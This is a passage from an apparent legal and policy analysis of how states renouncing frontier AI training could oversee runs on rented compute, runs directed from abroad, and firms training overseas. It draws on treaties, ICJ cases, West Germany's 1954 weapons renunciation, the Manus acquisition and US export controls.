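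The evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying was strong. Its government had been watching the strait closely for months and had fired at British cruisers in May. Lookouts had orders to report every movement. The court's experts estimated that laying the mines took two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. To test whether the coastguards could have missed the operation, the experts sent a blacked-out motor boat past a lookout post on a moonless night in January 1949. Observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres and could still see the boat at about 1,900.

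*Corfu Channel* would be difficult to apply to a training run, because its principle covers only acts that violate other states' rights, and training a large model harms nobody by itself. The other parties to a renunciation treaty would have a right to see the host keep its promise, but whether that promise covers foreign firms would depend on the treaty's wording. The principle would fit better if a model broke into computers in another country during its training.

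The word "knowingly" is also a problem. Albania lost partly because it watched its coast so closely, so a state that hosts rented computing might avoid knowing about training runs by never asking operators about their customers. Another government could point to a cluster's size and power consumption, but neither would show that anyone was training a model on it.

The operators know much more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud companies already record about their customers and how a regulator might use it. The records include:

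- identity details, such as names, bank details and the locations from which users log in;
- billing data, such as the type and number of chips a customer rents and for how many hours;
- technical data from the machines, such as power consumption and the traffic between them.

Operators do not normally see a customer's code or data. Customers can fake some identity details but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data.

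The billing data are enough to calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation, much as was done earlier for Tencent's chips in Indonesia. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, though the H100's published speed implies nearer 40,000. Few customers rent even 40,000, so a host would have only a handful of customers to watch.

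It is harder to tell what the customer is doing with the chips. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the outside. In one test, software using only such technical data sorted jobs from ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the test was of telling types of model apart, not training from use, and the researchers mostly generated the data by running jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also note that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. They suggest that operators ask large customers to declare what they are running and investigate if the data don't match.

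The host would need this information quickly. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's GB300 chips, the 35,000 that Washington approved for G42 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days. A government that checked twice a year, the interval for reports under Tlatelolco, would find out long after the run had finished. But the operator knows from the first day how many chips the customer has, and so how soon the customer could reach the limit. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, partly to catch customers who move a run from one operator to another to keep each operator's share small.

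A host that required such reports would know about large runs in the sense that mattered in *Corfu Channel*. It is less clear that a host would be in breach for refusing to collect them. The court referred to the means of inquiry at a state's disposal, and a government could argue that a private company's records are not at its disposal until it passes a law to obtain them. A renunciation treaty should therefore expressly oblige hosts to require the reports, instead of relying on the general principle.

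The records are least reliable when the lab owns the data centre, because the company reporting the run also wants to finish it. Google, for example, trains Gemini on its own machines. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases.

### Runs that staff in London direct

Suppose the United Kingdom has renounced frontier AI, and Google DeepMind engineers in London launch and monitor a run above the limit in an American data centre. It is unsettled whether this counts as training in the United Kingdom.

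The simplest answer is that training takes place where the chips are. The promise limits computation, which has a physical location that inspectors can visit. On this view, a British promise to stop training on British territory would not affect Gemini if Google's machines were all abroad. London could remain one of the world's main centres of frontier AI research without the government breaking its promise.

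If Google did part of the training in Britain, the government would still have to decide how to count it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and Google does 5% of a 10^26 run in a British data centre. The British part is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the limit. As with a run split between sites in one country, the treaty would have to count the whole run in every country where any of it takes place.

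The alternative is to treat training as also taking place where people direct it. The wording of CWC Article VII(1)(a) fits this reading best because it applies to persons on the territory, and the engineers are in London when they launch the run, wherever the chips are. But "anywhere on its territory" could be read as describing the place of the activity rather than the person, and the negotiators were probably thinking of chemical plants, which people did not run from another continent. Wording about places, such as Article VII(1)(b), fits less well because the London office is under British control but the computation happens elsewhere.

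If directing a run from British territory counted as training there, the British government would have to stop the London engineers from running the training. Google could then have staff in California launch and monitor the run while its London researchers kept designing the model. To prevent that, the government would have to ban other contributions too, such as writing the training code or preparing the data. A very broad ban might cover a researcher in London who publishes a method that colleagues in California later use. A more reasonable ban would cover only work that someone knowingly does for a particular run above the limit, although it would leave out much of the research on which the run depends.

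British officials would have some evidence to enforce such a rule. Login records could show that someone in London was directing a run, though users can disguise their location. In this case Google holds the records, and British officials can't search its American offices. They could question DeepMind Technologies Limited and its employees, who are under British jurisdiction.

This rule would overlap with a home state's control over its own nationals but would not cover the same people. It would bind an American engineer in London but not a British engineer in California.

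A treaty probably needs to cover both training on a state's territory and training directed from it. The UAE has large clusters but no lab of Google DeepMind's size, so a rule about direction alone would have little effect there. The United Kingdom has Google DeepMind, but a rule about location alone would restrict it very little if Google trains Gemini elsewhere. If the treaty doesn't define where training takes place, a British government would have a strong reason to say that it happens where the chips are, because it would then have to give up almost nothing.

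### The European Union regulates its market

The EU AI Act mainly regulates what companies sell or use in the EU, not what they do in its data centres, so its threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not give host states a ready-made rule. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers those that use AI systems in the EU, those elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU, and businesses such as importers. None of these categories depends on where a model was trained.

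The definition of a general-purpose model supports the same conclusion. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Springlex 2024, an online edition of the Act). The rules for general-purpose models would not seem to apply to an American lab that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in Finland and offered it only in the United States, but they would apply to a lab that trained in Abu Dhabi and sold its model in France.

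A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a run before it ends. But this duty applies only to companies the Act already covers, and the lab in Finland does not plan to sell in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act would cover the lab if it never sold the model but used it in its own European offices, because the Act treats some internal uses like a sale.

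An EU member state that renounced frontier AI would therefore need a separate law for its data centres. Unlike a territorial rule, the market test lets regulators act without knowing where the training happened. That would help with Gemini, but the test could not stop a run whose developer did not want European customers.

### Can hosts check, and what would they lose?

Governments may object that they cannot check what foreign companies do with tens of thousands of chips. The CWC required similar work of states with little experience of chemical weapons. Every party has to designate a National Authority to deal with the treaty organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW, this can be one or two people inside a ministry if the country has little chemical industry, while a country with a large industry may need a separate agency. The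 OPCW has run training courses for officials around the world since 1997.

Malaysia, with its many data centres in Johor, would need something closer to the separate agency. Still, few customers could exceed the limit, and the operators would do most of the daily recording. Smaller hosts would lack the expertise to tell whether the operators' records are true. International inspectors could check the records for them, much as the parties to Tlatelolco agreed to put their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards instead of each relying on its own checks.

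Limited capacity is a good reason for a state not to promise that no training run will ever take place on its territory, but a weak reason to refuse a duty to collect records and admit inspectors.

The objection about investment is more serious. Heim and colleagues warn that if only a few states act, customers and operators will move to countries with laxer rules, and that some governments may try to attract them, as Ireland has attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. A renouncing host would lose business, and the training run would go ahead elsewhere.

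How much a host would lose by banning foreign training runs depends on what its customers want the chips for. Stargate UAE could still sell inference, although a lab may be reluctant to rent chips that it can't also use for training. Malaysia would probably lose more, because its Chinese customers seem to want the chips largely for training and could move to Thailand or Indonesia.

Heim and colleagues propose common rules for many countries, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They also raise the possibility of selling advanced chips only to participating countries, though they see significant risks in this.

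Finished data centres can't move, so a host state that renounced after they were built would mainly lose future projects. Foreign owners might also claim compensation under investment treaties, arguing that the new limit had destroyed the value of a business the state had approved. A government considering renunciation could reduce this risk by writing the limit into its hosting contracts from the start.

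## Must a renouncing state control its own firms when they train abroad?

Suppose the United Kingdom has renounced frontier AI and the United Arab Emirates has not. A lab registered in England rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi and trains a model above the limit there. The UAE has promised nothing, so the other parties to the renunciation can complain only against the United Kingdom. They would have to show either that the run was the United Kingdom's own act or that the United Kingdom had a duty to stop it.

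The run would not normally be an act of the British state. The general rule, set out in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility (2001), is that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of bodies that exercise governmental powers. It is also responsible for the conduct of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct that it later adopts as its own (Article 11). It is not responsible for anything else its nationals do.

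The legal test for control is hard to meet. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and supplied the Contra rebels. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. A lab with some government research grants is much further from state control than the Contras were. British ministers would probably have to order or steer the Abu Dhabi run before it counted as Britain's.

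Two treaties set a stricter rule for places that no state owns. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space even when a private company carries them out, and it must authorise and continually supervise the company. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the deep seabed only if its home state sponsors it. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must also be a sponsor. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the convention's tribunal advised that a sponsor must make its best efforts to keep the company to the rules, and that a sponsor that has done so is not liable if the company breaks them.

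The seabed rule would handle a lab with an English registration and a Californian parent quite well, since both states would have to supervise it. But the rule works because nobody may mine without a sponsor. A lab whose home state refused to sponsor a training run could move the run to a host state that didn't require sponsorship.

### What West Germany renounced in 1954

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make atomic, chemical or biological weapons, but the promise applied only within its own territory. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made it in London on 3 October, while the Western allies were negotiating the country's rearmament and entry into NATO. He declared that the Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory" any of these weapons. The text is in GHDI's *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), from an online collection of German historical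 documents.

The promise was otherwise carefully drafted. Its annexes defined each kind of weapon, covered parts "especially designed for" atomic weapons, and exempted equipment for civilian use. West Germany also accepted supervision by its new allies. GHDI's summary describes the promise as a renunciation of developing, producing and using atomic weapons, but the text covers only manufacture on West German soil.

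In 1952, in connection with a planned joint army called the European Defence Community, Adenauer had undertaken to pass laws against developing, producing or possessing atomic weapons, a British minister told the House of Commons in March 1954 (Hansard, 1954). The French parliament rejected the joint army that August, and the October declaration was narrower. In November the MP Woodrow Wyatt asked whether anything limited West German stocks of atomic weapons, as opposed to their manufacture. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that another article on arms control already dealt with possession (Hansard, 1954).

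Adenauer had tactical reasons for the offer. He told his party's leaders that West Germany obviously couldn't make hydrogen bombs anyway, and that by volunteering he had weakened the French case for a control body over weapons production. Schwarz (1989) quotes these remarks in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* and argues that Adenauer never accepted non-nuclear status as permanent. Adenauer later claimed that the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him the promise would hold only while circumstances stayed the same. Count Kielmansegg, the only other German in the room, did not remember Dulles saying this, but he did remember Adenauer saying that they could talk further once he had his twelve divisions.

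*The Long Shadow of the Past* (Schrafstetter, 2024) points out that the promise left West Germany free to acquire nuclear weapons or to take part in producing them outside its territory. The government began to explore that option within three years. Schwarz reports that a few weeks after the 1956 Suez crisis, Adenauer told the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, that he was uneasy about having a friend with nuclear weapons when he had none. Mollet answered that in that case one must have them within five years.

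Much of the cooperation that followed was public. A US record at the National Security Archive describes a Franco-German arms agreement that the two delegations reported to allies in February 1957, and mentions rockets, a new tank and anti-tank weapons. In January 1958 the French, West German and Italian defence ministers met in Bonn and announced that they would develop and produce arms together, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks*.

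The nuclear part was discreet. In April 1958 the three ministers agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France, with West Germany paying 45%. Allies were suspicious. France's ambassador in London reported that a British diplomat had asked at a meeting in February whether the three governments had signed other agreements and which arms they covered (Chauvel (1958), in *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau*). Accounts of the American attitude differ. Isenbergh (1957), in *Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel*, passed on a paper about the cooperation when officials in Washington and London were growing uneasy. But Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* describes President Eisenhower as fairly permissive, and Schwarz notes that the Americans knew of the Franco-German talks.

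Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation soon after he took office in June 1958 because he wanted a French bomb under French control. The 1954 promise played no part in his decision, since its wording would have allowed a jointly owned plant in France even if West German money and engineers had built nearly half of it.

The plan probably would not have led to a West German bomb. Schwarz thinks that Adenauer would probably have built one if he could have, but that he considered it politically impossible and hoped at most for a share in another country's. Still, the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission took the loophole seriously. According to a Wilson Center summary, they told President Kennedy in 1963 that France might have seen West German help with the Pierrelatte plant as a way to "dodge" the 1954 commitment.

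A British promise that followed this pattern would be weaker than a promise "not to develop frontier AI". If the United Kingdom promised only that nobody would train above the limit "in its territory", the government could still pay for a run in Abu Dhabi, send its own researchers and bring the trained model back to Britain.

Germany's later promises removed the territorial limit. Riecke, in *Der Einfluß der Alliierten Vorbehaltsrechte auf den Bonner Kernwaffenverzicht*, notes that Germany repeated its renunciation several times, widening it each time. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 as a non-nuclear state, and the ban in Article II has no territorial limit. Schwarz describes how Adenauer campaigned against the treaty in the last months of his life, comparing it to a harsher version of the wartime Morgenthau Plan for dismantling German industry. In Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty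 (1990), which settled the terms of reunification, the two German states renounced the "manufacture and possession of and control over" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, again with no mention of territory.

A jointly owned bomb factory in France would have broken either of these promises. But both cover only what the German state does. Germany would not have breached either promise if a private German company had helped another government make such weapons, and by 1990 one such company had already given that help.

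### The German company at Rabta

In the 1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemicals company, designed and equipped a factory for Libya at Rabta. The factory produced mustard gas, though Libya called it a pharmaceutical plant. Imhausen used papers for a project in Hong Kong to hide the destination. A subsidiary of Salzgitter, an industrial group that the West German state then owned, drew up some of the plans, apparently believing the plant was for Hong Kong.

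American officials briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl on the plant in November 1988. His government at first said it had no evidence against German companies, then changed its position in January 1989, after the American press published the accusations. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for breaking export law and evading taxes.

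West Germany had not broken its 1954 promise on chemical weapons, because the factory was in Libya. The company's work was not an act of the state, and even Salzgitter's part probably wasn't, since state ownership alone is not enough. The government's embarrassment was political. Its export law had worked only because Imhausen had shipped equipment and plans out of Germany. If German engineers had built the factory from parts they bought elsewhere, that law would hardly have applied.

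Parliament closed this gap in November 1990 by amending the War Weapons Control Act. The amended act makes it a crime to develop or produce chemical or biological weapons, or to help someone else do so, normally punishable by at least two years in prison. Under section 21, it also applies to Germans who act abroad, regardless of local law, so Libya could not have protected a German engineer by making his work legal.

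### Clauses that follow a state's nationals

International agreements deal with nationals abroad in several ways, and only some of the wordings cover companies.

| Provision | Operative words | Does it cover a company that acts abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| CWC (1993), Article VII(1)(c) | "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Article III(1)(c) | "natural persons possessing its nationality" | No |
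| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Article 9 | "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control" | Probably |
| IAEA model Additional Protocol (1997), Article 2 | "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by" the state | Only if it has such a link to the state |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004), paragraph 2 | "prohibit any non-State actor" | Unclear |
| Resolution 1718 (2006), paragraph 8(c) | "by their nationals or from their territories" | Probably |
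| Resolution 1929 (2010), paragraph 7 | "entities incorporated in Iran or subject to its jurisdiction" | Yes |

Under CWC Article VII(1)(c), each party must extend its criminal law on chemical weapons to its nationals wherever they are, much as Germany had done three years earlier. The test-ban treaty has a nearly identical clause, but it has never entered into force because some of the 44 listed states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not.

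Both clauses cover only natural persons. This looks deliberate, because the neighbouring clauses on a state's own territory cover "natural and legal persons". The likely reason is that governments agree on who their citizens are but not on which companies are theirs. If a renunciation treaty copied this wording, the United Kingdom would have to forbid British citizens from training models above the limit in Abu Dhabi, but it would not have to forbid the English lab that employs them, signs the lease, pays for the chips and owns the finished model from doing so.

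The territorial clause may cover only activities on a state's territory. It could also be read more widely, so that the UK always has a company registered in England "on its territory" and the clause covers whatever that company does abroad. But a government under pressure to accommodate a large lab is unlikely to adopt the wider reading voluntarily.

### Would it be enough to prosecute the managers?

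A company acts through people, so the missing words may matter less than they seem to. Frontier runs need large budgets, which a few executives have to approve. Threatening those executives with prison is a stronger deterrent than threatening the company with a fine, and a British executive who wants to visit home again can't ignore a British warrant. Britain could prosecute managers who work in London in any case, if the ban covered directing a run from British territory.

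But several things would weaken the threat:

- The clause does not cover foreign managers abroad. An English lab could put an American in Abu Dhabi in charge of the run, and no British citizen need touch it.
- Prosecutors would have to prove what each person did and knew. In a large team, someone who prepared data or tuned part of the code may not know how much computation the finished run will use.
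- The accused may stay away. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and the UAE in this example has no such crime. The United Kingdom can drop that condition from its own statute but not from another state's extradition law.
- Trials are slow. Hippenstiel-Imhausen's conviction came about a year and a half after the briefing to Kohl, while a run of 10^26 FLOP on 35,000 GB300 chips would be over in about 40 days.

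After a conviction, the company would still have the model. A court needs some power over the company itself to make it stop a run, delete the model or hand over what it earned.

The United Kingdom has gone further than the CWC clause requires. Its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to acts abroad by British nationals and also by bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. A British renunciation law could use the same formula to cover the English lab. It would not cover a subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi or Luxembourg, although prosecutors could argue that the English parent had taken part in the subsidiary's run.

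German law, by contrast, has no criminal liability for companies, but the authorities can fine a company for an offence that its managers commit. The fine is usually capped at €10 million, but it can be higher if that is needed to take away the profit. Renting 35,000 chips for 40 days, at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $100 million, so a €10 million fine would add little more than a tenth to that cost. Taking away the profit would matter much more, but the profit would be hard to calculate for a model that had not yet earned anything.

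A clause modelled on Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention would be simpler. That article requires each party to prevent and suppress banned activities by "persons" under its jurisdiction or control, and does not limit the term to natural persons. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has almost the same wording. An English company is under British jurisdiction wherever it works. The word "control" might even cover the Abu Dhabi subsidiary, but governments would disagree about whether controlling a parent means controlling its subsidiary. Naming companies and their subsidiaries explicitly would be safer.

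### Runs that the state pays for or approves

The IAEA distinguishes research linked to the government from research that is not. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state tells it much more about its nuclear activities.

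Article 2 of the model text covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, which ordinary accounting would therefore miss. A state must declare such research wherever it takes place if the state funds it, specifically authorises it, controls it or has it done on its behalf. Otherwise, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about sensitive research on its own territory, chiefly on enrichment and reprocessing.

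If this wording had existed then, it would have covered an arrangement like West Germany's share of the Pierrelatte plant. France's declaration would not include a French company's private laboratory in Brazil. Brazil would have to report the laboratory if Brazil had signed the protocol and the work was sensitive.

Applied to AI, the wording would require the United Kingdom to declare a run in Abu Dhabi that the British government had paid for, but not one that the English lab paid for itself. In practice, it would be hard to tell which runs a state had funded. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, bought shares in OpenAI in 2024. If the UAE renounced frontier AI, other governments might say that it was funding OpenAI's runs in the United States, and the UAE would answer that a minority shareholder doesn't fund a particular run.

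The phrase "specifically authorized" would also penalise the more careful government. If the United Kingdom licensed its labs' runs abroad to keep them under the limit, it would have to declare every run it licensed, whereas if it did nothing about them, it would have authorised none and would have nothing to declare. A treaty could avoid this by requiring all parties to license their labs' large runs abroad.

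The protocol requires states to declare the research but not to stop it. A state must give IAEA inspectors access to the locations it has declared or, where it can't, make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The British government couldn't let inspectors into a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but it could require the English lab to hand over its contracts, bills and training logs.

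### Wordings from the Security Council

The Security Council has dealt with private firms more directly than most treaties do. It adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed. The network had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through companies in several countries. Paragraph 2 obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover accomplices and financiers.

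A company counts as a non-state actor, so the resolution does not have the CWC's gap. But it doesn't specify where states' laws must apply. A state that banned these acts only on its own territory could argue that it had complied, even if one of its companies had worked for a weapons programme abroad.

The resolution's definition of a non-state actor would cause a larger problem for AI, because it covers only a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the UAE licensed the English lab's training run, the lab could argue that it was acting under the UAE's lawful authority. A renunciation that borrowed this definition would cover secret runs but might not cover runs that a host government had approved, which would probably be the largest.

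Security Council resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea, obliges states to prevent the transfer "by their nationals or from their territories" of technical training, advice and assistance connected with the banned weapons. Either link is enough, so the United Kingdom's duty would cover a British engineer who advised North Korea from Dubai and a foreign engineer who did so from London. The resolution's phrase does not specify whether "nationals" includes companies, though governments have commonly applied such sanctions to them.

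Paragraph 7 of resolution 1929, which the Council adopted against Iran in June 2010, is the most thorough of these texts. Iran already held a stake of about 15% in the Rössing uranium mine in Namibia, and an indirect share in Eurodif, a French enrichment company. Under paragraph 7 it could not acquire an interest in uranium mining, enrichment or other listed nuclear activities in another state. The resolution also obliged all other states to block such investments on their territory, and it listed whose money they had to block:

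- the Iranian state and its nationals;
- entities incorporated in Iran or subject to its jurisdiction;
- anyone acting on their behalf or at their direction;
- entities that they owned or controlled.

This rule would have closed the gap in the 1954 promise, which let a state that may not build a plant at home buy part of one in a neighbouring country. It would also stop the move to a subsidiary in Luxembourg, because it covers ownership and control as well as incorporation. An AI version would bar a renouncing state and its companies from buying into training clusters or frontier labs abroad, so MGX could not invest in OpenAI's next funding round.

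The division of work is also unusual, because the state under restriction must not invest and the host states must enforce the ban. For a renunciation, that would be useful only if the host states had joined the treaty. The UAE in this example has no reason to turn away an English lab. The Council could bind the UAE because all UN members must comply with resolutions of this kind, but a treaty between a few renouncing states would not bind it.

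States disagree on whether paragraph 7 is in force today. The Council ended resolution 1929 in January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal with Iran. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure for restoring the old resolutions. They and the United States hold that all of those resolutions have been binding again since 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the three European governments had no right to use the procedure.

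### A lab that changes its nationality

Any clause based on a company's nationality gives the company a reason to change nationality. The recent case of Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as web research and coding, shows how much control a former home state can keep over a company.

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in 2025, the start-up closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. The parent company re-incorporated there, which also let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December 2025 Meta bought the start-up for more than $2 billion, which under the incorporation rule was an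 American company's purchase of a Singaporean one.

China disagreed. In January 2026 several regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus for possible breaches of export-control and technology-transfer laws, as Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. In March the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Meta replied that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to Liu (2026) in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*.

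A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a finished deal is hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with the United States, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But Meta gave way, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world". Manus also said that it would delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

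The Chinese government had jurisdiction over technology that engineers had developed in China and over two founders who were in the country, so it did not need to show that the company was Chinese. In the terms of the *Lotus* judgment, it enforced its rules at home, and the effects reached Singapore and California.

The case is a limited precedent because it concerned a sale, not a training run, and Manus is better known for its agent than for training frontier models. It also concerns what a former home state can do, not what it must do. A promise by China to control "companies registered in its territory" would have stopped covering Butterfly Effect on the day the company re-incorporated abroad, even though China evidently still had the means to act.

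A treaty could keep the old home state responsible for some years after a lab leaves. During that time the lab might have two home states, as a seabed mining company can have two sponsors. The treaty could also require a lab to get permission before moving its models, code and chips out of a renouncing state.

Not every government could do what China did. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country, subject to narrow exceptions, and British courts would look closely at an order that kept AI researchers from flying abroad. Liu also cites analysts who warned that heavy pressure might lead founders to start their companies abroad from the outset. If a lab has never been British, the United Kingdom has leverage only over its British staff.

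### Taxing firms that go abroad

The United States has recently considered restricting its companies' data centres abroad for different reasons. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said that they could but would pay a "tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he mentioned a planned site in Finland and argued that China would otherwise "take all of them".

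So far Trump has only threatened the tax, and he said he had not yet told his own officials about it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He gave no rate and did not say whether the tax would apply to existing sites, as Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* notes. He also named no legal basis. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress, and that Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

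A renouncing state could tax its own labs if they train abroad. It could collect the tax from the parent company's accounts without sending anybody into a foreign data centre, and it would not have to prove what each manager knew.

Although a tax might discourage runs above the limit, it could not satisfy a duty to prohibit or prevent them, because a state that lets a lab exceed the limit for a price has permitted the run. Trump's version also targets construction. An American lab that rented machines from an Emirati company would owe nothing, because it had built nothing, while an American company that built a data centre only to run finished models would pay in full. He also wants to bring the computing to the United States, where the same companies could train models as large as they liked.

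Some people in the Gulf see the threat as good for local business. The National reports that it could speed up home-grown AI development in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The newspaper quotes David Bach, president of a Swiss business school, who calls the unpredictability of American policy a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity" for the region. If American operators withdrew, companies such as G42 and Humain could take over more of the work. An American rule for American companies would not cover them, so Washington would have to rely on its control over the chips.

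## How do export controls follow goods and people across borders?

US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, and they also cover many chips that have never been there. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The EAR apply to both items and people abroad. They still cover an Nvidia chip when an Emirati company resells it, and some of the rules still apply to an American engineer who takes a job with that company. The European Union has narrower rules on people, and American nuclear law has stricter ones.

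### Rules that follow the chip

An item outside the United States is subject to the EAR if any of the following is true:

- It is of US origin, however often it has changed hands since.
- A foreign manufacturer built it with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% of its value.
- A foreign direct product rule covers it. These rules apply to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of that technology.

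The University of Warwick's *Brief Analysis of US Long Arm Jurisdiction in Export Control* describes this approach as based on the product's "nationality" rather than the company's.

Each foreign direct product rule covers only certain products made with American technology, and only for certain destinations, users or uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. BIS aimed a 2020 version at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and its subsidiaries. It added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China in October 2022, and more for chip-making equipment in December 2024.

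Take a GB300 chip, which Nvidia designs in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The EAR could apply to it at several points:

1. A server maker ships the chip from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. It has never been in the United States, but it is a direct product of American design technology. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for such chips to three groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE. The shipper therefore needs a licence unless an exemption applies, such as the July 2026 rule for G42 and Core42.
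2. The owner sells the chip to another company in Abu Dhabi. It crosses no border, but the EAR treat a change of user or use within a country as a "transfer (in-country)", which may need its own licence.
3. The new owner sells it to a buyer in Malaysia, which is a re-export. Malaysia is not in the three groups, so under the 2023 rule the answer depends mainly on the buyer. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the seller needs a licence. The terms of the original licence may also forbid the sale.
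4. The owner keeps the chip and rents time on it to a Chinese lab. No chip has moved. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not in itself an export, and Chinese labs have since used this gap to train on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

These rules depend on who has a chip and what kind of user they are, not on how much computation they do. If G42 had permission to buy 35,000 chips, it could use them for a training run of any size unless the permission set a limit. A renouncing state that copied the rules would have to add such a limit.

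If someone in Abu Dhabi resells a chip unlawfully, the United States can prosecute companies and people within its reach, refuse to license further chips, or put the seller on the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods and technology to the companies named on it. *Export Controls Without Borders*, by the New York law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, gives the maximum penalties for a wilful violation as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It also describes a June 2026 settlement with the German engineering company Bosch, two of whose German subsidiaries had exported about $72.4 million worth of foreign-made goods, including sensors, between 2020 and 2024. Bosch has a large American business to protect, but a small reseller in the Gulf might have nothing to lose in the United States except its supply of chips.

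Software keys give the supplier state some control after delivery. Since December 2024 BIS has applied the same controls to these keys as to the software or hardware they unlock, including keys that renew an existing licence. If a cluster in Abu Dhabi needed a new key every year, its American supplier might need permission to send each one. This control applies only to equipment that stops working without a key.

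A state has a weaker legal basis for controlling items abroad than for regulating people, because a product's origin is not a recognised ground of jurisdiction. European governments rejected a similar American claim in 1982, in a dispute over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality*, calls the United States the state most active in applying export controls to foreigners abroad.

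Other governments could make similar claims. The GB300 works alongside a processor that uses designs from Arm, a Cambridge company, so the United Kingdom could write its own direct product rule and claim control over many of the world's AI servers. That would be very ambitious for a government that had promised only to keep its own country out of frontier AI.

### Rules that follow the person

Rules about people fit a home state's problem better because they can cover someone who uses no controlled equipment. These rules differ in whom they cover. The table assumes that each rule restricts the activity in question.

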